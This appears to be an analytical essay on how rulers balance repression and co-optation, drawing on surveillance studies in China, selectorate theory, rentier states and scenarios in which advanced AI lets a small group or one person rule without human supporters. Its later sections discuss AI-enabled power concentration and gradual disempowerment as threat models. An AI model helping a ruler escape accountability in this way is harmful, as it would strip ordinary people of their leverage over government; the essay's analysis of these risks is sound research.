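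A ruler can reduce the uncertainty by holding partly competitive elections. Gehlbach and colleagues show that if he manages them well, winning persuades the opposition not to challenge him, even though some of his wins are fraudulent. But he may misjudge how a vote will go. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, mention Augusto Pinochet of Chile, who was confident he would win a 1988 referendum on extending his rule but lost.

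### Parliaments that reveal opponents

Bringing opponents into official institutions also gives a ruler information about them. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor (2014), in *A Dictator's Toolkit*, found that dictators who co-opted people through political parties and a legislature relied less on broad restrictions such as censorship, but more on torture and political imprisonment.

The proposed explanation is that a ruler can more easily identify and watch opponents who join a party or sit in parliament, and can judge how popular they are. He then has less need for censorship, which angers the whole population. But a rival with an official position can use it to build a following, so the ruler has more reason to single out that rival for attack. Mobutu fits this pattern, since his regime sentenced his former foreign minister to death.

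Co-optation therefore doesn't simply replace repression. A small group that rewarded its critics might still imprison those who used their new positions against it. But rulers who face strong rivals may be more likely both to create a legislature and to imprison more people, which could also explain the finding. Parties and legislatures are also only a rough measure of co-optation, since a ruler can buy people off without either. And if a legislature helps a ruler identify his opponents, better surveillance would give him less reason to keep one.

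### China's Golden Shield

The most direct evidence on whether surveillance changes what governments give people comes from Chinese counties. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2021) divides a government's opponents into radicals and moderates. Radicals organise protests, but they need moderates to join in. A government that can't tell them apart does best to spend money on things everyone can use, such as welfare or schools. This won't satisfy the radicals, but it keeps enough moderates from joining them. Once the government can identify the radicals, harassing or detaining them is cheaper than this spending.

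A ruler could also bribe radicals, but Xu doubts that stable dictatorships without oil wealth often do this. Radicals demand large bribes and may go on organising after taking the money. They also know that the ruler may stop paying once the danger has passed. Rewarding a few people can provoke protests from those who got nothing.

China's Ministry of Public Security proposed a national surveillance system, the Golden Shield Project, in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to internet monitoring and to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist booked a train to Beijing to deliver a petition, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop her. The second phase added street cameras.

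About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase of these systems by 2005, and some 280 finished later. Xu tested whether spending changed more after 2005 in the counties of the early prefectures than in other counties. To study the cameras, Xu used a database of political prisoners to compare about 660 pilot counties with the rest between 2006 and 2017.

| What Xu measured | Difference in counties with surveillance |
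|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | 3.6% to 11.6% higher |
| New political prisoners | About 0.1 more per county per year, when the average was 0.13 |
| Welfare spending | About 31 million yuan a year lower than expected |
| Agricultural spending | About 10 million yuan a year lower than expected |
| Education spending | No clear difference |
| Hospital beds | 2.4% fewer than expected |
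| Welfare centres and school pupils | No clear difference |

The range for security spending comes from two methods, whose results Xu treats as the lowest and highest plausible effects. Before the last and largest group of pilot counties got cameras, arrests there had followed almost the same trend as elsewhere. The shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture was about 60 percent larger than the increase in security spending, so that increase can't explain the whole shortfall.

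Spending on ordinary people still rose in counties with surveillance, but more slowly than in other counties. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on arrests. Some of the largest differences were in harvests of grain and oil crops, which depend on much besides government support. The spending data also end in 2007, only two years after the first phase was complete. By 2017, the pilot counties were arresting no more people than the others. Xu suggests that the police may already have caught most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide.

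Xu also couldn't rule out that officials gave private benefits to individuals whom surveillance had identified. Welfare and hospital beds are broad benefits, like the Syrian pay rises of 2011. The study suggests that surveillance makes such benefits less useful to a government, but it doesn't show that governments stopped buying off the people who could organise against them.

In a later paper, Xu (2023) finds that digital surveillance reduces political participation, and argues that such surveillance can spread quickly with little resistance because it is unintrusive.

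### Facial recognition and unrest

Later surveillance systems use AI to recognise faces. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' purchasing records. The police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether AI bought by police reduced unrest. Directly comparing places with more and less AI would have been misleading, because police buy it where there is trouble. Some weather conditions, such as thunder, help to predict whether unrest will occur in one place when it is occurring elsewhere in China. When the weather favoured unrest, places whose police had already bought a lot of AI had less unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, or by half where the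 police had also bought high-resolution cameras. AI purchases by public hospitals, banks and schools made no clear difference.

The one-quarter figure is uncertain, since the data fit anything from almost no effect to a reduction of nearly half. We also can't tell from it what the police did with the technology. If an official used facial recognition to find the leader of a strike and then promoted him, unrest might fall just as it would after an arrest. Beraja and colleagues mention in passing that AI could help autocrats target "sticks and carrots", but they didn't measure the use of either.

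Surveillance hasn't ended protest in China. The American nonprofit Freedom House (2026) recorded 5,343 acts of dissent there in 2025, 44 percent more than in 2024. In the last three months of the year, workers led just over half of the protests. These counts can't show how much dissent there would have been without surveillance.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, argues that earlier studies disagree partly because they treat all digital surveillance as the same. Visible cameras make people more careful about what they do on camera, while software that identifies individuals lets the authorities intervene. The paper finds that surveillance does more to stop protests in advance than to scare people out of protesting. Consistent with this, Beraja and colleagues also found that cameras without facial recognition didn't reduce unrest.

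### When is a reward worth paying?

Digital technology also helps people organise. Dragu and Lupu model a government and an opposition that both benefit from it. The government chooses r, the chance that it stops the opposition from organising. The opposition chooses p, its chance of winning if it does organise. In their worked example, these efforts cost r²/2t and p²/2t, so both get cheaper as the level of technology, t, rises. Each side adds effort until the cost of a little more equals the gain:

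r = tp and p = t(1 − r).

The government works harder against a more active opposition, while the opposition does less if it expects the government to stop it. Together the equations give r = t²/(1 + t²), so prevention (r) always increases with technology (t). The government's chance of falling, (1 − r)p, first rises and then declines as technology improves. Prevention increases even if technology helps only the opposition, because the government responds to the greater danger.

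The government in Dragu and Lupu's model can't offer rewards. Suppose it could promise the opposition a benefit worth a fifth as much as holding power, for as long as the government survived, and the opposition believed it. The opposition would then gain only four-fifths as much by winning, because it would lose the benefit. The last column of the table shows the most the government would give up for this deal, as a share of what staying in power is worth to it.

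| Technology (t) | Chance of stopping the opposition early | Chance that the government falls | Most it would pay for the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 18% | 3.6% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 32% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 80% | 8% | 0.4% |

In this example, rewards are most useful to the government when technology has made the opposition dangerous but hasn't yet made it easy to stop. After that, the government has little reason to offer them. Other formulas would give other numbers, and the example assumes that the government only needs the opposition to stay quiet. It might still reward a general or an engineer whose work it needed.

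Surveillance can also encourage dissent. *State surveillance and collective dissent* (Nandong, 2026) models a government that doesn't know how satisfied people are and must decide whether to repress them. Surveillance can frighten people, because they expect a better-informed government to repress more. But if they know officials are watching, activism also becomes a way to draw attention to political and economic problems. People can then act together, which distorts what the government learns and leads it to repress less on average. If officials responded to such complaints with benefits, surveillance could increase the number of people they rewarded.

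### Cheaper prisons or cheaper bribes?

A ruler who identifies an organiser can arrest her or offer her a job. Suppose a county has 10,000 people, of whom 100 are radicals. Giving everyone benefits costs 1 unit per person, or 10,000 in total. Detaining someone costs 20, and a bribe large enough to satisfy a radical costs 30. The table shows the cost of detaining or bribing everyone whom a surveillance system flags as a radical. "Accuracy" is the share of people the system classifies correctly, and it is the same for radicals and everyone else.

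| Accuracy | Radicals flagged | Others flagged | Cost of detaining them all | Cost of bribing them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 990 | 21,600 | 32,400 |
| 95% | 95 | 495 | 11,800 | 17,700 |
| 99% | 99 | 99 | 3,960 | 5,940 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

Giving benefits to everyone is still cheaper at 95 percent accuracy, but at 99 percent, prison and bribes are both much cheaper. Better surveillance can therefore explain why a ruler would cut general benefits, as Xu's theory predicts. In this example, though, it doesn't explain why he would choose prison over bribes, because that depends on what each costs. If bribes cost 15 instead of 30, he would prefer them to prison at every level of accuracy.

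Mistakes may still affect a ruler's choice between bribing opponents and jailing them. Bribing the wrong person wastes money, but jailing the wrong person may turn her and her family against him. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that rulers can't escape this problem, because flagging more people causes a backlash from those who posed no threat, while flagging fewer misses real threats. China has swung between the two. If AI became accurate enough to make such mistakes rare, imprisonment would lose one of its main disadvantages. Bribes would also become more reliable, because the ruler could see whether an opponent he had paid was still organising.

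AI may struggle to become that accurate, because frightened people give it misleading data. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* (2025) argues that more repression leaves less information that is useful for training AI. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) describes how Yang tested this idea on 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, using a social media company's model for scoring political sensitivity. He found that self-censorship and insincere support could severely impair an automated censor.

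The people whose views a ruler most wants to know may be the most likely to hide them. *Surveillance Silences the Informed* (2026) finds that in Kazakhstan, it is informed people who censor themselves when they think the state is watching. But a ruler doesn't have to rely on what people say. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* points out that surveillance in China also uses data from transport networks and payment systems, and a person can't easily fake her travel and spending for years.

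None of these studies compares targeted punishments with targeted rewards. Xu counted arrests and public benefits, Beraja and colleagues counted unrest, and Yang tested how well software classifies posts. Dragu and Lupu drew their results from models, as did Nandong. Private favours rarely appear in databases, so researchers would struggle to tell whether surveillance had made them more common.

Rulers can use the same information to punish opponents or to win them over. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and distributed the list throughout the bureaucracy. According to research that Xu cites, the earnings of people on the list then fell by 5 percent and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. Officials could have used the same list to offer jobs to people who agreed to change sides.

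The Chinese evidence also comes from a state that still uses many people to control others. PRIO describes a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations behind the digital tools. Rulers have to reward these people too, unless AI can replace them.

### Ruling by managing information

A ruler who controls what people believe may need to bribe and imprison fewer people. Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman argue that many modern autocrats are "spin dictators", who persuade the public that they are competent and hide most of their repression, rather than "fear dictators", who rule through open violence.

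*How Modern Dictators Survive* (2015) describes a public that judges its ruler by living standards, state propaganda and what a better-informed elite says in independent media. An incompetent ruler can improve his propaganda, censor the media, pay the elite to keep quiet, or equip the police to put down protests. But he has to fund these measures with taxes that make people poorer. Censorship and co-optation are substitutes, because either one stops the elite from telling the public the truth. Both become more useful as the ruler invests in propaganda. Repressing protests is a substitute for the other three.

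AI could therefore reduce or increase a ruler's need for co-optation. If it made censorship cheap, he would have to pay fewer journalists and experts to stay silent. If it mainly made propaganda more convincing, their silence would become more valuable to him, because they could still contradict it.

Other researchers doubt that managing information usually replaces repression. Gehlbach and colleagues find that it does replace repression if rulers can easily build up their security forces. If doing so is moderately hard, rulers who can manipulate information choose more repression. They also cite models in which propaganda works better once a government has repressed the most sceptical citizens, because the rest are easier to persuade. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova 2026) reviews this research and concludes that censorship, propaganda, surveillance and repression form a single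 system, which scholars should study as a whole.

Talgatova also notes that rulers need to know what elites intend as well as what the public thinks. The Chinese studies are mostly about petitioners, activists and protesters, and a minister who knows how the surveillance works can avoid it better than they can. With advanced AI, the best-informed people might be the engineers who ran the ruler's systems. Even if everyone else believed his propaganda, he would still have to reward the engineers for staying silent or force them to.

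## Whose support would rulers with advanced AI still need?

The engineers who run a ruler's AI systems could still threaten him after he had stopped worrying about soldiers and journalists. According to selectorate theory, which was developed to compare dictatorships with democracies, how much he would have to pay them depends partly on how many people's support he needs and how easily a rival could do without them.

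### The winning coalition and the selectorate

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system by the size of two groups. The winning coalition, W, consists of the supporters a ruler must keep to stay in power. The selectorate, S, is everyone the ruler could draw those supporters from, such as the voters in a democracy or the members of a ruling party.

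The size of the coalition affects whether the ruler gives people private payments or public goods. Suppose he has $1,000, which could pay for a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If he needs ten supporters, they would rather split the money and get $100 each. If he needs 100, each would get only $10, so they would prefer the public good, which the rest of the population would get too.

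A larger selectorate, the pool of people from whom a ruler can choose supporters, tends to make a ruler's current supporters more loyal. A challenger might need a general's help to seize power, but afterwards he can replace the general with someone else from the pool. The general knows this, so the current ruler can keep his support with a smaller reward than the challenger is offering.

A simplified version of the model, with only private rewards, gives the amount. The state has revenue R each year, and the ruler divides M of it equally among his W supporters. They value a reward next year at d times the same reward this year.

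1. A supporter who stays loyal gets M/W every year, worth (M/W)/(1 − d) in total.
2. A challenger can give each of his own supporters R/W in his first year, by handing out all the revenue.
3. From then on he pays out only M a year, as the old ruler did, and a defector has a W/S chance of being among the people who receive it. This prospect is worth d/(1 − d) × (W/S) × (M/W).

The ruler survives if loyalty is worth at least as much as defection. Setting the two equal gives the smallest share of revenue he can get away with spending:

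M/R = (1 − d)/(1 − dW/S)

The formula applies when the coalition is at most about half the selectorate. The table uses d = 0.9 and revenue of 1 million.

| Supporters needed (W) | Selectorate (S) | Share of revenue spent | Pay per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 18% | 36 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10% | 1,009 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10% | 10,009 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10% | 100,009 |
| 10 | 20 | 18% | 18,182 |

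If AI reduces the number of supporters a ruler needs from 5,000 to ten, his total bill falls by almost half, but each remaining supporter costs nearly 300 times as much. In the last row, the selectorate shrinks as well, perhaps because only 20 people understand the systems. A challenger would then need ten of the same 20 people, so a defector would have an even chance of keeping her place. She therefore has less reason to be loyal, so the ruler's bill goes back up to 18 percent.

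A ruler who needs one person's support pays almost as much in total as a ruler who needs 100 people's, because a challenger could offer that one person everything. Replacing most of his coalition with AI therefore saves him little, but replacing the last member ends the payments and saves him a tenth of the state's revenue every year.

All this assumes that a challenger would inherit the revenue. If the AI systems that produced it obeyed only the current ruler, and a challenger could capture just a tenth of the revenue, the ruler with ten supporters out of 10,000 would need to spend only about 1 percent of it.

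### Problems with the theory

In the model, supporters are certain to keep their places as long as the ruler survives. Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, objects that dictators often purge the people around them, as Stalin and Mao did. If supporters are just as unsure of their future under the ruler as under a challenger, the ruler has to match the challenger's full offer and keeps nothing for himself. Most rulers fall between these two cases. In the example with ten supporters, the ruler's bill would rise from 10 to 18 percent if each supporter had only a 50 percent chance of receiving any later reward, and to 53 percent if the chance were 10 percent.

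Automation could have a similar effect. Suppose each year there is an even chance AI will make the supporters unnecessary, whoever is in power. They would then care much less about future rewards, and the ruler would have to spend 55 percent of his revenue to keep their support. Engineers who expect to lose their jobs to AI in two years may be the hardest to win over by offering them long careers.

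The theory also gives every supporter the same weight and pay, though one engineer who can shut down a data centre may matter more than 50 officials. People outside the selectorate can't act in the model, so it leaves out popular uprisings. Its ruler can't imprison anyone and never loses power.

Researchers also disagree about how well the evidence supports the theory. Democracies have large winning coalitions almost by definition, which makes it hard to separate the effect of coalition size from other effects of democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of the theory's statistical results disappear when the analysis properly adjusts for how democratic each country is. The formula is therefore a better guide to whether a ruler would need to spend more or less to keep support than to how much the ruler would need to spend.

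### Losing the need for soldiers and taxpayers

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites selectorate theory in explaining why AI could make dictators more secure. If AI systems that followed a dictator's commands ran the state and prevented uprisings, he would no longer need supporters who could abandon him. Romania's soldiers stopped shooting at crowds in 1989, which a police force of drones and robots wouldn't do.

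Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that could happen without anyone planning to seize power. They call it gradual disempowerment. Companies replace workers with AI because their competitors do, and governments replace officials because AI is cheaper and rival countries are adopting it. Each decision may be sensible, but together they remove several reasons that governments have had to treat people well:

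- **Taxes.** Most governments depend heavily on taxing their citizens, so they benefit from a healthy and educated workforce. A government that lived off the profits of AI would have less reason to care, like one that lives off oil.
- **Force.** A government can't do too much harm to the communities from which it recruits its soldiers and police, because they may overthrow it or let others do so.
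- **Law.** Officials and judges decide how to apply the rules, and can refuse to carry out an order that they consider wrong.

Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and to draft those laws. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that AI systems, if governments can control them, don't build their own followings as ambitious officials do, so a ruler wouldn't have to offer them governorships.

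Workers would lose influence as well. According to *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, a strike gets much of its power from the losses it can impose. A general strike that would stop most production today might stop only a small part of it if machines did the rest.

The history of voting rights gives some support to these fears. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why elites shared power with ordinary people. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws passed around the time of major wars, when governments needed millions of willing soldiers. Industrialists also came to depend on educated workers, though von Knebel doubts that this persuaded many individual industrialists to share power, since schooling takes decades to pay off and benefits every employer. If governments extended the vote mainly because they needed soldiers and workers, advanced AI would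 remove both reasons.

### Concessions under threat of revolt

Elites may also have shared power because they feared revolution. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that this threat was the main reason Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave poorer people the vote. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Taxes then rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927.

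Acemoglu and Robinson explain why it might not have been enough for the elite to offer money and keep the vote to itself. People can threaten a revolution only in some years, such as during an economic crisis, and once the danger has passed the elite has no reason to go on paying.

Suppose poor people have an income of 10 a year, and the elite can raise it to 20 in a year when the poor could revolt. A revolution would give the poor 15 every year, after the losses from fighting that destroys part of the economy. If they value each year at 90 percent of the one before, revolution is worth 150 in total. The table shows the total they can expect if they accept the elite's money instead, depending on how likely they are to be able to threaten a revolution in any later year.

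| Chance of a threat in a later year | Value of accepting payments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 164 | Payments are enough to prevent a revolution |
| 20% | 128 | Payments fail, so the elite extends the vote |
| 0% | 110 | Payments fail, so the elite extends the vote |

The vote is worth 200 to the poor, because they are the majority and can use it to give themselves 20 every year. Well-organised people may receive benefits without gaining power, because the elite knows they could rise up again. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

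The last row resembles the position of people who could still overthrow their government but expect AI to make this impossible soon. They would do better to demand a lasting share of power than to accept temporary payments. But Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite can't take the vote away once it has been granted. An elite that no longer feared a revolution might do so, and if everyone expected this, the vote would be worth no more than the payments.

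On these numbers, people would do best to revolt while they still could, but the model probably understates how difficult this would be. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the poor as a single actor, reasoning that revolutionaries can deny the rewards to anyone who didn't take part. A real population would face the collective action problem, and many people wouldn't believe that this was their last chance.

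Von Knebel thinks it unlikely that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries where many people own guns are no more likely to be democratic. Gun ownership is weak evidence, since a strike or a mutiny can bring down a government even if the public is unarmed. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class also contributed, especially to votes for women. Whether voting makes the poor richer is also less clear than their model implies. In *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (2013), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues describe the existing evidence as full of contradictions and note that the rich can capture a democracy.

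If elites shared power because they needed workers and soldiers, automation alone could end the arrangement. If they shared it because they feared a revolt, they would also need machines that could put one down.

### Neglect instead of co-optation

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that elites who no longer needed or feared the public would have no incentive to fund a universal basic income, the regular payment to everyone that many people expect to replace lost wages. They might also abolish public schools, health care and pensions, which he thinks exist largely because employers need workers.

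He imagines a wealthy family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, spends the profits on food and clothes, and hires cooks and gardeners. It pays taxes at almost every step. With advanced AI, the factory could make robots to grow the family's food and run its household. The family would then need neither customers nor staff, whereas even a medieval lord depended on his steward, butcher and blacksmith. The government would have no sales or wages to tax.

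A ruler in this position wouldn't bribe ordinary people and might not bother to persecute them. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. He also considers a future in which anyone can run advanced AI cheaply, so a few companies can't dominate the economy. Power would be less concentrated, but owners of capital might still have no use for human workers.

Rulers might support people they don't need, out of pity or vanity. If AI made the economy 100 times larger, a basic income that would cost 20 percent of today's output would cost 0.2 percent of the new total. Carvalho doubts that elites would feel much obligation to people they never met, but this is uncertain, and even a few generous members of a very rich elite could support a large population.

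Elites might also benefit everyone while pursuing their own interests. In the $1,000 example, ten supporters preferred $100 each to a public good worth $20 to each person. If AI could turn the same $1,000 into something worth $200 to each person, the supporters would choose the public good. Carvalho replies that elites could keep many such benefits within their own circle, including the results of medical research. They could restrict access to a drug more easily than to clean air.

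Even so, ordinary people would depend on the ruler's charity. In the selectorate model, they lose out when a ruler needs fewer supporters, and they have no means of objecting if he stops providing it.

### People who would be hard to replace

Complete automation may be a long way off, and until then a ruler would still have to satisfy some people. AI companies are a useful place to look for such people, because they have probably automated more of their own work than most organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, though people still supervised the work (Campbell, 2026).

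OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day that its human researchers work, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure of 3.1 days measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, while people decide what needs doing. The figure therefore doesn't mean that agents could replace three-quarters of the staff. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

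METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's progress from August to October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised METR. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup, mainly by assisting researchers. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

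The researchers therefore still have a great deal of leverage, and they may keep it for longer than their share of the work would suggest. If people did only 5 percent of the work but the rest depended on it, they could still stop everything. There would be fewer of them, so a ruler would have reason to pay each one more, as he does in the selectorate table when his coalition shrinks.

That period could be short. The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in about six months. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI that can develop its own successor without people isn't inevitable, but could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for.

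AI laboratories may also be easier to automate than the rest of a state. Their research happens mostly on computers, while an army has to move, repair and supply physical equipment. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* concedes that autonomous forces would still need supply chains, maintenance and organisation. Rulers might therefore have reason to keep rewarding generals after they no longer needed programmers, although robots could eventually do the repairs too.

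Chip makers would be harder to control because many of them are abroad. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. An American president can't promote these companies' executives or give them a seat in his cabinet, and their governments may want something in return for the companies' cooperation. But if the companies refused to sell to him, the chips he already had would keep working, so the refusal would do more to slow the growth of his power than to threaten his current position.

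Judges, legislators and senior officials have a different kind of leverage, because a ruler may need a law or a court's permission even if AI could write a better judgment than any judge. Their refusal matters as long as the people who carry out orders, such as soldiers and engineers, are willing to disobey illegal ones. Once machines carry out the orders, their refusal matters only if the machines also refuse illegal orders.

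Members of a ruling group would also still need one another's support. If ten people jointly controlled advanced AI, the selectorate model suggests that each could demand large rewards for her loyalty, because she knows that a rival would need her too. Carvalho expects a government that loses its income tax to have to make a deal with AI companies, giving them influence over how it spends the money they provide. Its leaders would then depend on a few executives instead of millions of taxpayers. Rulers would still co-opt other powerful people while neglecting everyone else.

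If the AI systems obeyed only one member of the group, he could rule without the others. He would have what Svolik calls an established autocracy. Whether a small group has to keep sharing power may therefore depend more on who can give its AI orders than on how capable the AI is.

### From many supporters to none

The table gives one plausible order in which people might lose the power to refuse, assuming that AI systems do what their controllers want. A country could automate its army before its offices, or stop at any stage.

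| Stage | Who could still obstruct a ruler | Whom he would have most reason to buy off | Position of ordinary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assists people, as in late 2026 | Soldiers, police, officials, judges, workers, voters, AI researchers and chip makers | Commanders, legislators, heads of AI companies, and anyone who could organise a mass movement | They can vote, strike and protest, and the state needs their taxes |
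| AI does most office work and research | Soldiers, technicians, chip makers, senior officials and the few researchers whom AI can't replace | Commanders, key engineers, and foreign suppliers and their governments | Strikes by office workers have little effect, but protests can still succeed if soldiers refuse to shoot |
| Machines do most military, police and industrial work | People who can alter or shut down the systems, foreign suppliers, and other members of the ruling group | A few dozen or a few hundred insiders, each at a very high price | They depend mainly on laws that the machines and insiders still respect |
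| The systems maintain themselves and obey a small group | Members of the group, and foreign states with comparable AI | Other members of the group | They depend on the group's goodwill |
| The systems obey one person | Foreign states with comparable AI | Nobody at home | They depend on one person's goodwill |

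## What could such rulers offer, and would anyone believe them?

Rulers who still depended on a few engineers or generals would have to offer them something worth having and persuade them that it would last. Advanced AI would probably make such rulers far richer, but it could also make their promises harder to believe.

### What could they give away?

A reward gives a ruler more control if he can choose who gets it, take it away from people who turn against him, and keep it scarce. The table applies these tests to six kinds of reward. Its answers are inferences, since nobody has yet governed with advanced AI.

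| Reward | Can the ruler choose who gets it? | Can he take it away? | Would it stay scarce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular income | Yes | Yes, by stopping the next payment | Only if he keeps most people poor |
| Shares in AI companies | Yes | Not easily once the owner has sold them | Yes, because new shares dilute the old ones |
| Access to the best AI or to computing power | Yes | Yes, within seconds | Yes, while the best systems need expensive hardware |
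| Jobs reserved for people | Partly, since such rules usually cover whole occupations | Slowly, by changing the rules | Yes |
| Medical advances | Usually, but not the end of an epidemic | Only if patients need repeated treatment | Only if he restricts treatments that are cheap to copy |
| Rank and titles | Yes | Yes | Yes, if he grants few of them |

Access to AI looks especially useful for control because a ruler can take it away. A judge might come to rely on an AI system to manage her savings, diagnose her illnesses and draft her judgments, and its owner could cut her off as soon as she ruled against him. She would lose much less if a system that anyone could download were nearly as good. A treatment that slowed ageing, if one were invented, could give a ruler an even stronger hold if patients needed a new dose every year, though a one-off cure would give him no hold over the people he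 had cured.

Jobs reserved for people may depend on rulers more than it appears. Parents might prefer human teachers, but the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) points out that somebody must still have a reason to fund the schools.

Rulers could also pay everybody. Rose Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours how this might work in a country like the United States. In her scenario, nobody has a job, so the candidate who offers the best handouts wins. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems biased in favour of the technology companies that run them. Voters go along with this because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe.

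Like the welfare spending in Xu's theory, payments to everyone could leave would-be organisers with few followers. If officials still counted the votes honestly, voters could punish a candidate who cut the payments, so a promise to keep paying would be fairly safe. But they could not use their votes to change anything all the candidates agreed on.

### Oil states as a precedent

The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people. According to rentier-state theory, its rulers can buy political quiet with jobs and subsidies, and citizens who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, give the example of Saudi Arabia, where citizens get well-paid government jobs and in return don't organise politically.

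When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of new spending, including housing and 60,000 jobs at the Interior Ministry. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, cites this spending as a temporary concession, which gives people money without changing who holds power. The monarchy survived, but it had also banned demonstrations, so its survival can't be attributed to the money alone. Syria's smaller concessions that year didn't prevent an uprising.

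Researchers disagree about whether oil generally keeps autocrats in power. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that countries that exported more oil were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that these countries might have been dictatorships anyway. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. Ross and Jørgen Andersen answered in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits from foreign companies. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether AI profits go to the state, a few companies or many shareholders.

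Oil states differ greatly in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept the oil money.

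*The Intelligence Curse* takes this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. They expect oil-rich rulers to enrich themselves and neglect everybody else unless those rulers face a serious threat. Oman's Sultan Qaboos faced such a threat, and spent his first years in power fighting a Marxist-led rebellion in the province of Dhofar.

Norway has oil too, and it remains a democracy. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. One explanation is that Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Another, which Hadshar suggested to 80,000 Hours, is that oil provides only about 30 percent of Norway's government revenue, compared with about 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. She expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually, a level of dependence on one source that even Norway has not experienced.

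### The intelligence curse

Governments that lived off AI might neglect their people as some oil states do, a danger that Drago and Laine call the intelligence curse. They expect it to be stronger than the oil states' curse. An oil industry still needs some workers, and the rulers of oil states have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI might need no workers and would not run out.

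They see two ways to avoid the curse. A country could have institutions strong enough to use the income for the public good, as Norway does, or keep an economy that depends on human work. They have little confidence in threats of revolt like the one in Oman, because a ruler could withdraw his concessions later, and AI surveillance and armed drones might make revolt hopeless.

Oman's history is some evidence against the first of these objections, since public health kept improving for decades after the sultan defeated the rebels. But Omanis could have rebelled again, and when they protested in 2011, the sultan promised 50,000 new jobs. No oil state has yet shown how rulers behave once their people can't threaten them at all.

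### Testing the authoritarian bargain

In what political scientists call an "authoritarian bargain", citizens give up political influence in return for economic security. Desai, Olofsgård and Yousef, in *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains*, model a ruler who can offer citizens money, policies closer to the ones they want, or both. Citizens accept if the offer is worth at least as much to them as an attempt to overthrow him. If the attempt succeeds, they get all his income and choose the policies. If it fails, they get no money and he does as he likes.

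Suppose an equal share of all the ruler's income is worth 1 to each citizen, choosing the policies is worth another 1, and living under his policies is worth 0.5. Suppose also that the value of money to citizens rises with its square root, so the first payments matter most. If p is the chance that an uprising would succeed, a ruler who concedes nothing on policy must hand over a share of his income equal to

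2.25 × p².

That comes to 81 percent if an uprising has a 60 percent chance of success and 9 percent if it has a 20 percent chance. If it has no chance, he doesn't have to pay anything.

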